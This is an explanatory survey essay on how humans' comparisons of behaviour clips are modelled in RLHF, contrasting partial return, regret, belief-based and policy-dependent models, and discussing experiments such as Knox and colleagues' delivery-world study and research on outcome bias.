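The researchers don't seem to have biased the test towards regret. They included some clips that ended early, which helps partial return. Calculating regret exactly would have been too slow, so the regret learner estimated it from a set of policies optimal for other reward functions. The researchers removed any policy that was also optimal for the true rewards, which made the learner's task harder.

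The result has a narrower scope than the theorem. None of these worlds involved chance, so regret and change in expected return were identical, and the simulation supports both equally. All the worlds were small grids of the same general type, in which episodes can vary in length, a condition under which partial return is known to perform poorly. The percentages count comparisons at different dataset sizes on the same worlds, so those comparisons aren't independent.

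### What the criterion leaves out

The proof for regret assumes unlimited answers about every pair of clips, far more than anyone will ever collect. The 10-by-10 map that Knox and colleagues used with real people has nearly 30 million pairs of three-move clips. The simulation partly addresses this concern.

The assumption that the evaluator knows the optimal values is harder to defend. Both the proof and the simulation generate answers from exact regret. If a person is wrong about the best route, their answers identify the policy they *believe* is best, and the learner copies the mistake. Partial return has a real advantage here. A person who is bad at planning can still report that coins are good and sheep are bad, and a computer that knows the map can then do the planning itself. This division of labour seems sensible whenever computers plan better than people do. (Whether perfect play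 is the right standard at all, if the trained agent won't achieve it, is a further question.)

Identifiability also applies only to the task in which the person gave the answers. Suppose the win in the gamble is worth either 11 or 15. The agent should gamble in both cases, so a noiseless person who judges by regret gives the same answers, and the learner can't tell the two values apart. This matters if the chance of winning falls to 45%, because the gamble is then worth −0.55 with a win of 11 and 1.25 with a win of 15, and the learner doesn't know whether to gamble. Noise would help the learner distinguish the two values, because the logistic rule predicts that 62 people in 100 would favour the gamble at 11 and 92 in 100 at 15. So learning from regret also relies on noise if the learned rewards must still work when the task changes.

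An algorithm that assumes people judge by regret also needs more computation, because it has to keep recalculating the best possible play. Knox and colleagues report that their regret algorithm was slower and that its loss fluctuated during training, so they kept the best reward function it found rather than the last. They argue that the extra computing time is worthwhile because the algorithm needs fewer human answers, and they expect faster approximations to follow. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point to one later method, contrastive preference learning, which assumes regret but avoids the repeated planning by learning a policy directly.

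Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also write that, even with a perfect description of how people judge, a designer might want people to follow a different model because it makes learning easier, needs fewer answers or comes with a mathematical guarantee. Regret has the guarantee and did better with limited data in the simulation, but partial return is easier to compute. Which matters more presumably depends on whether human answers or computing time is scarcer.

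### Could an irrational person be more informative?

If we want informative feedback, the ideal evaluator may not be rational. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this for demonstrations, where a learner infers someone's reward function from their actions. They found that a biased person can reveal more about their reward function than a rational one, provided the learner knows about the bias.

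Their driving example shows why. A driver who plans well merges between two cars whether or not they care much about speed, so watching them reveals almost nothing about their values. A short-sighted driver merges if they care little about speed but leaves the road to overtake if they care a lot. In a simulation with four possible reward functions, complete knowledge of the driver's reward function would have amounted to 1.39 units of information. The driver who planned seven steps ahead revealed 0.004 units, and the one who planned three steps ahead revealed 0.70.

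Chan and colleagues also simulated eight biases, including excessive optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control over chance events, in 20 small random tasks. With enough data, seven of the eight led to better inferences than rational behaviour did, at least at their most helpful strength. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, which distorts how people perceive gains and losses. Using the best strength for each bias favours the biases, and many other strengths made inference worse. But the result still refutes the idea that rational behaviour is always the most informative.

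They also prove that the gap can be as large as possible. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two options, and the better one is worth either 1 or 2 more than the other. A rational person always picks the better option, so their choices don't reveal the size of the difference. A person who follows the logistic rule picks it 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 88% of the time if it is 2, so the difference can be worked out from how often they pick it. The same effect helps partial return with the gamble, and it has the same drawback, because the learner needs many answers to estimate the percentages.

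Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act irrationally, for example short-sightedly, when they give demonstrations, but they didn't test this on anyone. Their simulations also show that the learner needs a roughly correct model of the person's bias. A learner that treated a biased person as merely noisy sometimes did worse than one that made no use of the person's behaviour.

I don't think these results carry over neatly to comparisons.

 

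A rational evaluator can reveal things that a rational demonstrator can't. A perfect demonstrator never makes a mistake, so the learner never sees what they think of one, but an evaluator can judge a clip of a car leaving the road without having to drive that way. If the evaluator follows the logistic version of regret, the share of their answers favouring the merge will depend on how bad they consider the detour, which in turn depends on how much they value speed.

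### People who are trying to teach

People may also adjust their behaviour because they know a machine is learning from it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) calls a person *literal* if they simply pursue their goal and *pedagogic* if they choose their behaviour to teach the machine.

Suppose a robot wants to know whether it may walk on the grass, and starts out thinking both answers are equally likely. A literal person who is happy to walk on grass uses the grass half the time and the pavement half the time. A pedagogic person who is happy to walk on grass always uses it, to show the robot that it's allowed. If the robot sees someone on the pavement and assumes they are literal, it should put the chance that grass is forbidden at two in three. If it assumes they are pedagogic, it should be certain. That certainty is useful if the person is teaching, but the robot will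 be wrong if they just happened to take the pavement.

Milli and Dragan prove that the safer assumption is the literal one. They call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes it is watching. From best to worst, with ties possible, the four pairings are:

1. a person who teaches, watched by a pedagogic robot
2. a person who teaches, watched by a literal robot
3. a person who simply pursues their goal, watched by a literal robot
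4. a person who simply pursues their goal, watched by a pedagogic robot

Each step down the list has a short proof. The pedagogic robot is the best response to a person who teaches, so it does at least as well with them as the literal robot does. A person who teaches, by definition, gets at least as good a result from the literal robot as a literal person does. The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so it does at least as well with them as the pedagogic robot does. The pedagogic robot and a person who teaches are therefore the best pairing, but the same robot with a literal person is the worst.

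The pedagogic robot did even worse with real people. Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid with coloured tiles, some of which carried a penalty. Half the experiment was a teaching condition, in which people earned a bonus if a learner did well after watching them. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the rewards slightly more accurately than the pedagogic one, though the difference wasn't significant. This seems to be partly because people taught inconsistently. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal one for only 70% of people in the teaching condition.

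They also show that a model which predicts people's behaviour better can be worse for inferring what people want. In their example, the learner starts with a mistaken belief about how common each set of values is, and the worse-predicting model's errors happen to offset this. The case is contrived, but it shows that a good fit to human answers doesn't guarantee a good reward function.

Informativeness seems worth having in a preference model only if people can follow the model reliably. Choosing a model for its informativeness alone would lead to some absurd rules. For example, a person could spell out their whole reward function in binary by clicking left for 0 and right for 1, and no ordinary preference model would convey as much information. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots may be better if people find them easier to teach. The same argument could favour partial return over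 regret wherever people find regret hard to judge.

### Collecting answers under both models

A designer might not have to choose just one preference model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of answers under different models, because each set can contain information the other lacks, as in their lottery ticket example.

The gamble at even odds shows why neither set can replace the other. Under regret, the winning and losing clips always tie, since both show the same decision. The learner can tell from the answers whether the gamble is worth taking but not which result is the good one, and noise doesn't change this. That doesn't matter while the odds are fixed, but it matters a great deal if the agent later gets some control over the result. From answers given under partial return, the learner can tell which result is good, but without noise it can't tell whether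 the gamble is worth the risk. With both sets, the learner knows whether the agent should gamble and which result it should aim for if it gets the chance.

The two kinds of answer could also complement each other in the delivery world. Answers based on partial return could show how much worse brick is than white road, while a few answers based on regret could rule out any reward function under which the van should never arrive.

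Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offer this only as an idea for future work. The learner would need to know which model produced each answer, and people would have to keep the two ways of judging separate. If someone's pleasure at a win affected how they judged the decision, it would distort the answers that were meant to add new information.

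## Should people judge by perfect play or by what the agent will manage?

Regret measures how much worse each action is than the best one available, assuming the agent plays perfectly afterwards. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) argues that trained agents rarely play perfectly, so people who judge by this standard can teach an agent to attempt things it can't do safely. Knox, who led the work that proposed regret, co-wrote the paper.

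### The cliff road

In their example, a car can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff edge or by a longer road well away from it. The short road is better for a car that never slips. But a car that copies the short drive imperfectly may go over the edge, and so may a car that copies it exactly and then drives badly after the clip ends.

With rewards like those in the delivery world, a small chance of falling is enough to change which road is better. Suppose the short road takes four moves and the long road eight. Each move before the last loses 1 point, arriving earns 50 and falling loses 50. A perfect car gets 47 by the short road and 43 by the long one. If the car falls on a fraction $q$ of its trips by the short road, that road is worth about $47 - 97q$, so the long road is better once the car falls on more than about 4% of those trips. Someone who judges by regret, assuming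 a perfect car, gives the long road a regret of 4 and the short road none. The logistic rule predicts that 98% of such people would choose the short road, however often the real car falls.

### Judging by an imagined driver

Dandekar and colleagues propose a *belief-based preference model*, in which people judge each action by what they think the agent will do next. Without discounting, the score is

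$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t, a_t), \qquad A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here, $\pi_{\text{belief}}$ is the person's guess at how the agent will behave after training. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is like $Q^*(s,a)$, except that the agent follows policy $\pi$ after the first action. Subtracting $V^{\pi}(s)$ gives the *advantage*, which measures how much better the action is than the imagined agent's usual behaviour. The score is the negative of regret if the person imagines a perfect agent, but a good action can score above zero if they imagine a worse one.

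The researchers' case study is a fork with a safe action worth 0 and a risky action that leads to a second choice, where the agent can either win or lose. If winning is worth 10 and losing costs 10, the value of the risky action depends on how well the agent makes the second choice:

| How often the imagined agent picks the losing action | Value of the risky action | Better choice at the fork |
|---|---|---|
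| Never | 10 | Risky |
| 1 time in 10 | 8 | Risky |
| 5 times in 10 | 0 | Tie |
| 6 times in 10 | −2 | Safe |

Nothing in the task is random, and the agent controls both choices. But a person who compares clips of the first choice can influence only that one, so for them the agent's second choice is a risk.

The cliff road also involves slips during the clip, and whether the model captures these depends on how we describe them. If each move has a fixed result and a slip is just a bad move by the car, the values in the middle of the clip cancel, as they do for regret. This leaves

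$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_n) - V^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_0)$$

Two clips that start at the same junction and both reach the destination then differ only in their rewards. The cliff road scores 4 higher however clumsy the person thinks the car is, and that belief matters only if a clip ends before the car arrives. But if a car that is steering correctly can also slip, the cliff road is like the lottery ticket. Taking it is a bad decision for a clumsy car, and the advantage doesn't count the luck of getting through safely.

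### The belief that gives the best result

Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief for people to hold when they compare a fixed, finite set of pairs of clips. Each way of answering leads to some trained policy, and a belief is ideal if it leads people to give the answers that produce the policy with the highest expected return. That policy is the best that training can reach from those pairs, but it may be far from optimal. This standard differs from identifiability, which asks whether unlimited answers would determine the optimal policies.

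The two standards agree when people give unlimited answers without noise and the agent can represent and carry out any policy. People should then assume perfect play. In the fork, unlimited answers would include comparisons at the second choice, from which the agent would learn to win, so people should value the risky action at 10. If answers are few or noisy, or the agent can't carry out the best policy, people may do better to assume less than perfect play.

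The reason the agent falls short seems important. If a car slips because its steering is unreliable, the task description can include the slips, so that steering straight ahead occasionally sends the car over the edge. The best policy in that task takes the long road if slips are common enough. Someone who judges by ordinary regret would therefore give the right answer, unless they imagined a better car than the one they have. The objection to regret is stronger when the agent falls short because it has learned from too few answers, since an accurate description of the car and the road wouldn't include those mistakes.

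### How much a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Suppose a person's belief matches the ideal one except that they misjudge the value of a single action in a single state by $\delta$. Let $J$ be a policy's expected return from the start of the task, $\pi^*_{\text{post}}$ the best policy training can reach, and $\pi^{\delta}_{\text{post}}$ the policy trained on this person's answers. Then

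$$J(\pi^{\delta}_{\text{post}}) \ge J(\pi^*_{\text{post}}) - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Misjudging an action by 2 therefore leads to a loss of at most 20 with a discount factor of 0.9, and at most 4 with a factor of 0.5. The delivery world has no discounting, so the limit there is infinite and doesn't help.

The theorem assumes that people compare single steps and answer without noise. It also assumes that the policy is a table with a separate entry for each state, and that training produces a deterministic policy that respects every answer. The argument then has four steps:

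1. In each state, the trained agent takes the action that the person believes is best.
2. Misjudging one action can change the agent's choice in only one state.
3. The choice changes only if the misjudgement is at least as large as the real gap between the two actions, so the agent loses at most $\delta$ each time it chooses wrongly.
4. The agent can't visit that state more often than at every step. With later visits counting for less, the total is at most $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \ldots = 1/(1-\gamma)$.

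The limit is usually very loose because few agents spend all their time in one state. In an appendix, the researchers give a tighter version that weights each mistake by how often the trained agent visits the state. A mistake in a state the agent visits often can therefore do much more harm than one in a state it rarely visits.

The third step needs the ideal belief to be accurate, meaning that its values are the ones the trained agent will achieve. The definition alone doesn't guarantee this, because it accepts any belief that leads to the best policy. For example, suppose the fork has a discount factor of 0.9 and training will teach the agent always to win at the second choice. People who believe the agent will lose there 49% of the time still choose the risky action, so their belief counts as ideal. Someone who believes it will lose 51% of the time values the risky action only 0.36 lower,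 so the agent should lose at most 3.6. But that person's answer makes the agent play safe and lose 9. Dandekar and colleagues describe the ideal belief as accurate, so they presumably mean to include only accurate beliefs.

If people misjudge several actions, the researchers replace $\delta$ with the largest error. This seems slightly too generous, because someone who undervalues the best action by 1 and overvalues another action in the same state by 1 can make the agent lose almost 2 on each visit. The paper also gives a bound for noisy answers, but only as a qualitative guide. It has no bound for neural networks, in which an error about one state can change the agent's behaviour in others.

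### A grid with two cliffs

Dandekar and colleagues ran a simulation on a 7-by-7 grid. The agent starts in one corner and the goal is in an adjacent corner, with two cliff cells between them. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 200, and falling off a cliff gives −200. The shortest route around the cliffs takes eight moves and passes right beside both of them. The discount factor is 0.7, so a reward of 200 on the eighth move is worth about 16 at the start.

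The agent makes a random move on a fixed share of its steps, which stands in for whatever might limit a real agent. The simulated person giving feedback assumes the agent will play as well as possible given a certain amount of noise, but may be wrong about the amount. The researchers generated answers from the belief-based model on 100 random trajectories and trained the agent with contrastive preference learning. Because every trajectory runs from the same corner to the goal or a cliff, beliefs can change the answers under the model's formula only if the random moves count as chance.

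The table gives the average return of the trained agent, with 20 random seeds:

| Noise the person assumes | Actual noise 0 | Actual noise 0.1 | Actual noise 0.3 | Actual noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

The accurate belief gives the best result for three of the four agents, although its lead at 0.3 is small and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The researchers explain that answers based on an underestimate of the noise teach a noisy agent to walk close to the cliffs, where it often falls.

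When the agent's noise is 0.1, assuming a perfect agent gives 3.11, while the accurate belief gives only 1.47. By the researchers' own definition, the false belief is closer to the ideal because it leads to a better policy. The learning algorithm may be the cause, but an accurate belief still doesn't guarantee the best result, even in a small grid. Moving closer to the truth can also make the result worse. For the noisiest agent, assuming noise of 0.1 is more accurate than assuming none, but the agent does much worse.

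Assuming perfect play also does better in the table than the argument about the cliff road would suggest. Wrongly assuming a perfect agent lowers the return by at most 1.09 compared with the best belief in the same column, while assuming noise of 0.3 for an agent that has none lowers it by 6.21. If all four agents are equally likely, assuming perfection gives an average return of about −0.4, and the other beliefs give between −2.1 and −2.8. Assuming perfection still gives the best average if we leave out the perfect agent. Someone who had no idea how noisy the agent would be should therefore assume perfect play, at least in this grid. Dandekar and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and it does show that assuming perfect play can be a mistake.

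### Judging by the agent on the screen

A person could also judge by how the agent behaves now. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, make this assumption in an algorithm that trains a policy directly from comparisons of segments, without first learning a reward function. For a segment of $L$ steps, the score is

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\,\hat Q(s_L,a_L)$$

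The last term is the person's estimate of what the agent will collect from the final step onwards if it keeps behaving as it does in the clips. The estimate can be wrong by up to $\nu$. Like bootstrapped return, the score has no term for the value of the starting state.

Assmus and colleagues object to judging behaviour by regret because people may not know what perfect play looks like. They think it is easier to watch an agent and extrapolate. Dandekar and colleagues' objection applies even to someone who knows exactly how a perfect agent would play. They also want people to judge by the agent that training will produce, which may be much better than the one they are watching.

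Showing people longer clips can reduce the effect of bad forecasts in SP3O. With a discount factor of 0.99, a forecasting error keeps 96% of its size in the score for a 5-step clip, but only 61% for a 50-step clip. But people can watch fewer long clips in the same time, which makes the training signal noisier. In a simulated running task, the best clip length increased with the total amount of viewing.

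No people took part in these experiments. In the robot tasks, the simulated evaluator's forecast came from the rewards the agent later collected, so the results show how well the algorithm works with good forecasts but don't test whether people make such forecasts. The method also needs new answers throughout training. With episodes of 1,000 steps and clips of 50, the set-up works out to 900 pairs per update and 50 simulated answers per pair, or 4.5 million answers over 100 updates.

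Some evidence suggests that people take an agent's current behaviour into account. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green cells. Each participant was told that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and it behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the green cells but wasn't the shortest. On a scale from −50 to 50, the median rating for its first step was 24 if the dog had been bad, −23.5 if it had been alright and −18 if it had been good.

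MacGlashan and colleagues model such ratings as the advantage under the agent's *current* policy. In this model, a trainer praises an action that improves on the agent's usual behaviour, but criticises the same action once the agent has learned something better. They designed a learning algorithm, COACH, around this idea and showed that it converges to a local optimum if the ratings equal the advantage. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) contains a convergence proof for a later variant. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) calls this kind of feedback policy-dependent, in contrast to feedback such as regret, which measures the agent against a fixed ideal.

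Comparisons should be less sensitive to the agent's habits than ratings are. If two moves start from the same state, the same $V^{\pi}$ is subtracted from both scores, so it cancels. A history of bad behaviour can make a mediocre move look good on a rating scale, but under this model it can make that move beat a better one only by changing what the person expects the agent to do afterwards.

### Answers that go out of date

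Suppose that when the agent takes the risk at the fork, it currently goes on to pick the losing action 6 times in 10. People who judge by its current behaviour choose the safe action at the fork, and they choose winning over losing at the second choice. An agent trained on these answers would win every time it took the risk, but it also learns never to take it.

Another round of questions could fix this, because people who knew about the improvement would value the risky action at 10. Many reinforcement learning algorithms similarly evaluate the current policy, improve it and evaluate it again. But people have to give new answers each round, and they have to notice that the agent has improved. That is difficult at the fork, because an agent that always takes the safe action never shows anyone that it would win if it took the risky one.

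Reusing old ratings is awkward for the same reason. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapted COACH to neural networks and stored people's ratings so that the agent could learn from each one several times. The algorithm corrects for the agent's changing behaviour by giving a stored move more weight if the agent has become more likely to make it, and less weight if less likely. But the rating itself stays the same, so praise for a beginner's improvement still counts as praise even when the agent could do better.

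In the grid experiment, an agent with no noise earned an average return of 1.71 when trained on answers that assumed noise of 0.3, compared with 7.92 when trained on answers that assumed perfect play. A designer who collects one set of answers early and uses it to train successively better agents may therefore hold them back.

The ideal belief would avoid this problem, but to hold it, people would need to know what training will produce, which depends on the learning algorithm, the task and their own answers. Dandekar and colleagues acknowledge that this may require the knowledge of an oracle, and they use the ideal only as a theoretical reference point. They suggest telling people about the agent's known limitations or regularly showing them clips of its latest behaviour. They found that showing people a video of good or bad driving could change their answers, but they haven't yet tested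 whether human answers changed in this way produce a better agent.

Known physical limitations seem the safest thing to tell people about. A car that can't turn sharply still won't be able to after training, so answers that allow for this should remain useful. Clips of the agent's latest behaviour also show mistakes it might soon stop making, and allowing for those is a good idea only if people can answer again later.

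## What do people do when nobody steers them?

The most direct evidence on how people compare clips without steering comes from the delivery world. Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 comparisons there from people who had learned the rewards but had no advice on how to use them to choose between clips. They then tested whether partial return or regret better predicted the choices.

### Who answered

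The instructions told participants that the aim was to maximise the van's profit. Their practice drives ended with two episodes on the map used in the clips. This may have encouraged them to think about the rest of the trip, which partial return ignores, so the teaching wasn't perfectly neutral between the models.

Knox and colleagues paid each person $5 and accepted only Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with an approval rating of at least 99% and at least 100 completed jobs. They still discarded 93 of the 143 participants. Of these, 58 scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a test of the rules, and the other 35 at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 gave the 1,812 answers, which covered 1,245 different pairs of clips.

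The sheep rule is strict, since a single wrong click in about 50 answers could exclude someone. It probably doesn't favour either model, because both predict that people will avoid the sheep. But it leaves only the most careful third of participants, so the answers are tidier than a designer could expect from ordinary crowdworkers.

### Which clips they compared

If both models favour the same clip in a pair, a person's choice reveals little about which model they follow. The researchers therefore sorted all possible pairs of three-move clips by the difference in reward collected and the difference in how much the state value changed, and chose many pairs for which partial return and regret favour different clips. Some pairs started in the same cell and others in different cells, and in some pairs both clips ended the episode.

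This is a sensible way to compare two theories, but the size of any gap between them depends on which pairs are chosen. The gap might well be smaller if the pairs were drawn at random.

The first round of data collection produced 1,437 answers. On the scale from the simulation (0 for random driving, 1 for optimal), the reward function learned from these answers with regret scored 0.999, while the one learned with partial return scored −12.7, far worse than random driving. The problem with added constants probably caused the low score, since both clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before the episode ended.

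Knox and colleagues collected a second round purely to help partial return. In some of the new pairs, one clip ended the episode and the other didn't. In others, one van reached its ending earlier than the other, as in the example with added constants, and these pairs made the difference. When the researchers removed only those pairs, partial return fell back to −12.7, while regret stayed at 0.999. (They put the second round at 311 answers, which leaves 64 of the 1,812 unaccounted for.)

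The results below use both rounds unless stated otherwise. They therefore show how partial return performs after a designer has noticed its main weakness and collected data to fix it.

### A modest lead for regret

To compare predictions, the researchers used nine-tenths of the answers to rescale the rewards for each model, then measured the loss on the remaining tenth. They did this ten times, with a different tenth each time.

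| Preference model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Weighted mix | 0.548 | 58% |

The last column is $e^{-\text{loss}}$, a geometric average. Regret is ahead of partial return by only two percentage points. With this many answers, the lead is unlikely to be due to chance, although the answers came from only 50 people. But predictions of single answers based on regret would often be wrong.

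No model could have come close to a loss of zero, because an answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 under any model. The weighted mix is a fairer standard. It combines the value of the starting state, the reward collected and the value of the final state, with the weights that best fit the answers. Partial return and regret are both special cases. Partial return achieves half of the mix's improvement on guessing, and regret about five-sixths. Regret does rather well by this standard, and most of its remaining loss comes from noise that no weighting of these three quantities would predict.

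Careless clicking doesn't seem to explain the noise. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Knox and colleagues added a fixed share of random answers to each model and found no improvement to three decimal places, perhaps because they had already excluded careless people.

### Where the van starts and where it ends up

Regret could have predicted better for some incidental reason, so the researchers also tested directly whether people care about anything besides the reward collected. They took all the pairs in which the first clip collected exactly 1 less than the second. Partial return predicts the same split for all of them, but people chose the first clip more often when it had done more than the second to improve the van's prospects. The rank correlation, which would be zero if only collected reward mattered, was at least 0.3. Pairs with a gap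 of 2 showed the same pattern (p < 0.0001 for both gaps). No other gap had enough varied pairs for a test.

This test lumps the start and the end of the clip together. The weights in the mix separate them. Here they are rescaled so that collected reward counts as 1:

| | Start value | Reward collected | End value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return with accurate estimates | 0 | 1 | 1 |
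| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best fit to people's answers | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave the van's final position almost as much weight as they would if they were judging by regret, but corrected for its starting position only about half as much. On this measure, their judgements were roughly halfway between regret and an accurate version of bootstrapped return.

In the earlier example, two vans each make two perfect moves on plain road, one starting five moves from the destination and the other fifteen. They tie under regret. With the fitted weights before rescaling (−0.18, 0.34 and 0.32), the nearer van leads by 1.4, so about 80 people in 100 would choose it. People apparently give an agent some credit for a good starting position that it did nothing to earn.

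The half correction could also be an average of two groups, with some participants correcting fully for the starting position and others ignoring it. A single set of weights for all 50 people would look much the same in either case. The difference matters to a designer because two types of people would need two preference models, and a single compromise model would describe neither type.

### Learning from a few answers and from many

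A small advantage in prediction could have a large effect or almost none on the reward function that a system learns. Knox and colleagues split the 1,812 answers at random into equal parts and had each model learn from each part separately.

With about 180 answers or more, both models always learned rewards that led to near-optimal driving. Regret's average return was still higher in nearly every case, but the difference had little practical importance. With between 18 and 91 answers, regret reached near-optimal driving more often. The difference in return was significant at the 0.05 level for every sample size they tested except the smallest, for which p was 0.076. (They ran the test only where they had at least five parts to compare.)

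They also tried a model that adds the end value to the reward collected and ignores the start value. The regret model did at least as well at every sample size, even though people seem to give the start value only half the weight it has in the regret model.

Regret's advantage was less consistent when the researchers tested the learned rewards on 100 new maps with the same price list. The two models did about equally well after learning from 18, 181, 906 or 1,812 answers, and regret did better with the numbers of answers in between. After learning from 91 or 362 answers, partial return fell short of near-optimal driving about twice as often as regret did. Some of this variation is presumably chance, since there is no obvious reason for the lead to vanish at 181 answers and return at 362.

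A few hundred answers were plenty because the learner had to estimate only six numbers, one for each feature of the map. A neural network learning a reward function for a complicated task has to estimate far more, so even thousands of answers might be comparable to the small samples here. If so, the choice of model would matter more than the large-sample results suggest, but an experiment on a 10-by-10 grid can't establish that.

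### Good decisions or good luck?

None of these clips involved chance, so regret and change in expected return have the same loss, 0.573. The dataset therefore can't show whether people judge the van's decisions or how its prospects have changed.

Research is more helpful here on *outcome bias*, the tendency to rate a decision more highly because it happened to turn out well. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 by asking 20 people to rate medical decisions that had led to success or failure. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome for a given decision. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this as the only replication and counts it as successful.

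The effect was large. Ratings after success and after failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, depending on the comparison. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who heard about a success rated the decision more highly than 78% to 86% of those who heard about a failure. Aiyer and colleagues found a difference of 0.64 standard deviations even among people who said that outcomes should *not* count when judging a decision, although the estimate is imprecise (0.21 to 1.08).

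These people were asked to judge the quality of a decision, and luck still swayed their answers. Someone asked only which clip they prefer has even less reason to ignore luck.

A very small outcome bias can also change an answer. Suppose a person scores behaviour by its negative regret plus some fraction of its luck. A fraction of zero gives the regret model, and a fraction of one gives change in expected return. The winning lottery ticket described earlier scored −0.5 for the decision and 9.5 for luck, so anyone who counts more than a nineteenth of the luck will prefer the winning purchase to not buying a ticket. People could therefore be much closer to the regret model than to change in expected return and still give an answer that is wrong under the regret model.

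Paying attention to outcomes is sometimes reasonable. If a person doesn't know how slippery a road is, a crash is evidence that driving fast was a bad idea. The bias is clearest when the person already knows the odds, as with the lottery ticket.

Comparing two clips side by side might reduce the bias. Effects were smaller in the original experiment, at 0.21 to 0.53 standard deviations, and there each person rated the same decision with both outcomes. Some participants said they gave the same rating twice because they remembered the first one. But only 20 people took part, and the two experiments calculated the effect differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Most comparisons in RLHF also differ from this setup, because someone who compares a lucky gamble with a safe choice sees two different decisions and never sees the same gamble fail.

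### The same behaviour, different feedback

A preference model assigns a fixed score to a given clip, but people's responses also depend on what they think the responses are for. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. The researchers told some participants that an AI system would learn from their decisions.

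According to WashU Arts & Sciences' account of the work, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and the sums ranged from $1 to $6. People who thought they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when this cost them money. They kept doing so after hearing that the training had stopped.

The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives, so we can't conclude that people set out to teach machines to be better than they are themselves. In WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that the set-up may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) contrasts an intuitive response driven by social norms with a deliberate attempt to maximise personal gain. The persistence of the change seems hard to explain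 by deliberate calculation alone, since rejecting money cannot train an AI that is no longer learning.

These participants made their own choices with real money, so the studies don't show that comparisons of clips would change in the same way. But people who give feedback to an AI system usually know that a machine will learn from it, and this knowledge may change what they choose even when nobody prompts them. That could be good if they use their feedback to express how they would like everyone to behave, but it's a problem for a learner trying to predict what they would do for themselves.

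Feedback can also depend on how well the agent has been doing. In the virtual dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, people rated the same step differently depending on the dog's earlier performance. Regret can't explain the difference, because the step was equally far from the best one each time.

The researchers' own model doesn't fit perfectly either. If people rated a step only by how much it improved on the dog's habits, an alright dog that repeated its usual step should have got about zero, and a good dog that got worse should have got the lowest rating. Instead, the alright dog's average rating was −18.3, which was clearly below zero and the lowest of the three, though not significantly lower than the good dog's −10.8. Since people also rewarded the bad dog for improving, they seem to have considered both the dog's record and the shortest route.

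Standards may even shift within a single session. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used data from 50 people who watched agents learn to bowl, search for treasure and play hide-and-seek, and gave a running score between −1 and 1 for five or ten minutes per task. Ji and Chen used an image-recognition network to plot similar clips close together, and found that neighbouring clips often had very different scores. This was clearer in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek than in bowling. They suggest that people reward exploration early on but later penalise the same behaviour because by then they expect the agent to head for its goal.

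The explanation is plausible, but the plot is weak evidence for it. The plot shows how similar the clips look and what scores they got, but not when people gave the scores. The same scatter could come from fatigue, slow reactions, or clips that the network treats as similar but that differ in ways that matter to a person. Ji and Chen do report better results overall from a method that compares scores only within windows of about five seconds, which fits the idea that standards are steadier over short periods.

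Both the dog experiment and this one used ratings of single behaviours. Asking people to compare behaviours instead would solve only part of the problem. Comparisons aren't affected when a person becomes stricter and marks every clip down equally, but they do change if the person stops valuing exploration.

### The closest match

For short clips in a world without chance, regret and change in expected return are equally good simple descriptions of how people judge behaviour, and both are better than partial return. For tasks that involve chance, change in expected return seems the better guess, because it lets lucky outcomes raise a behaviour's score. This is an inference from ratings of medical decisions, and people probably give luck some weight, but not full weight.

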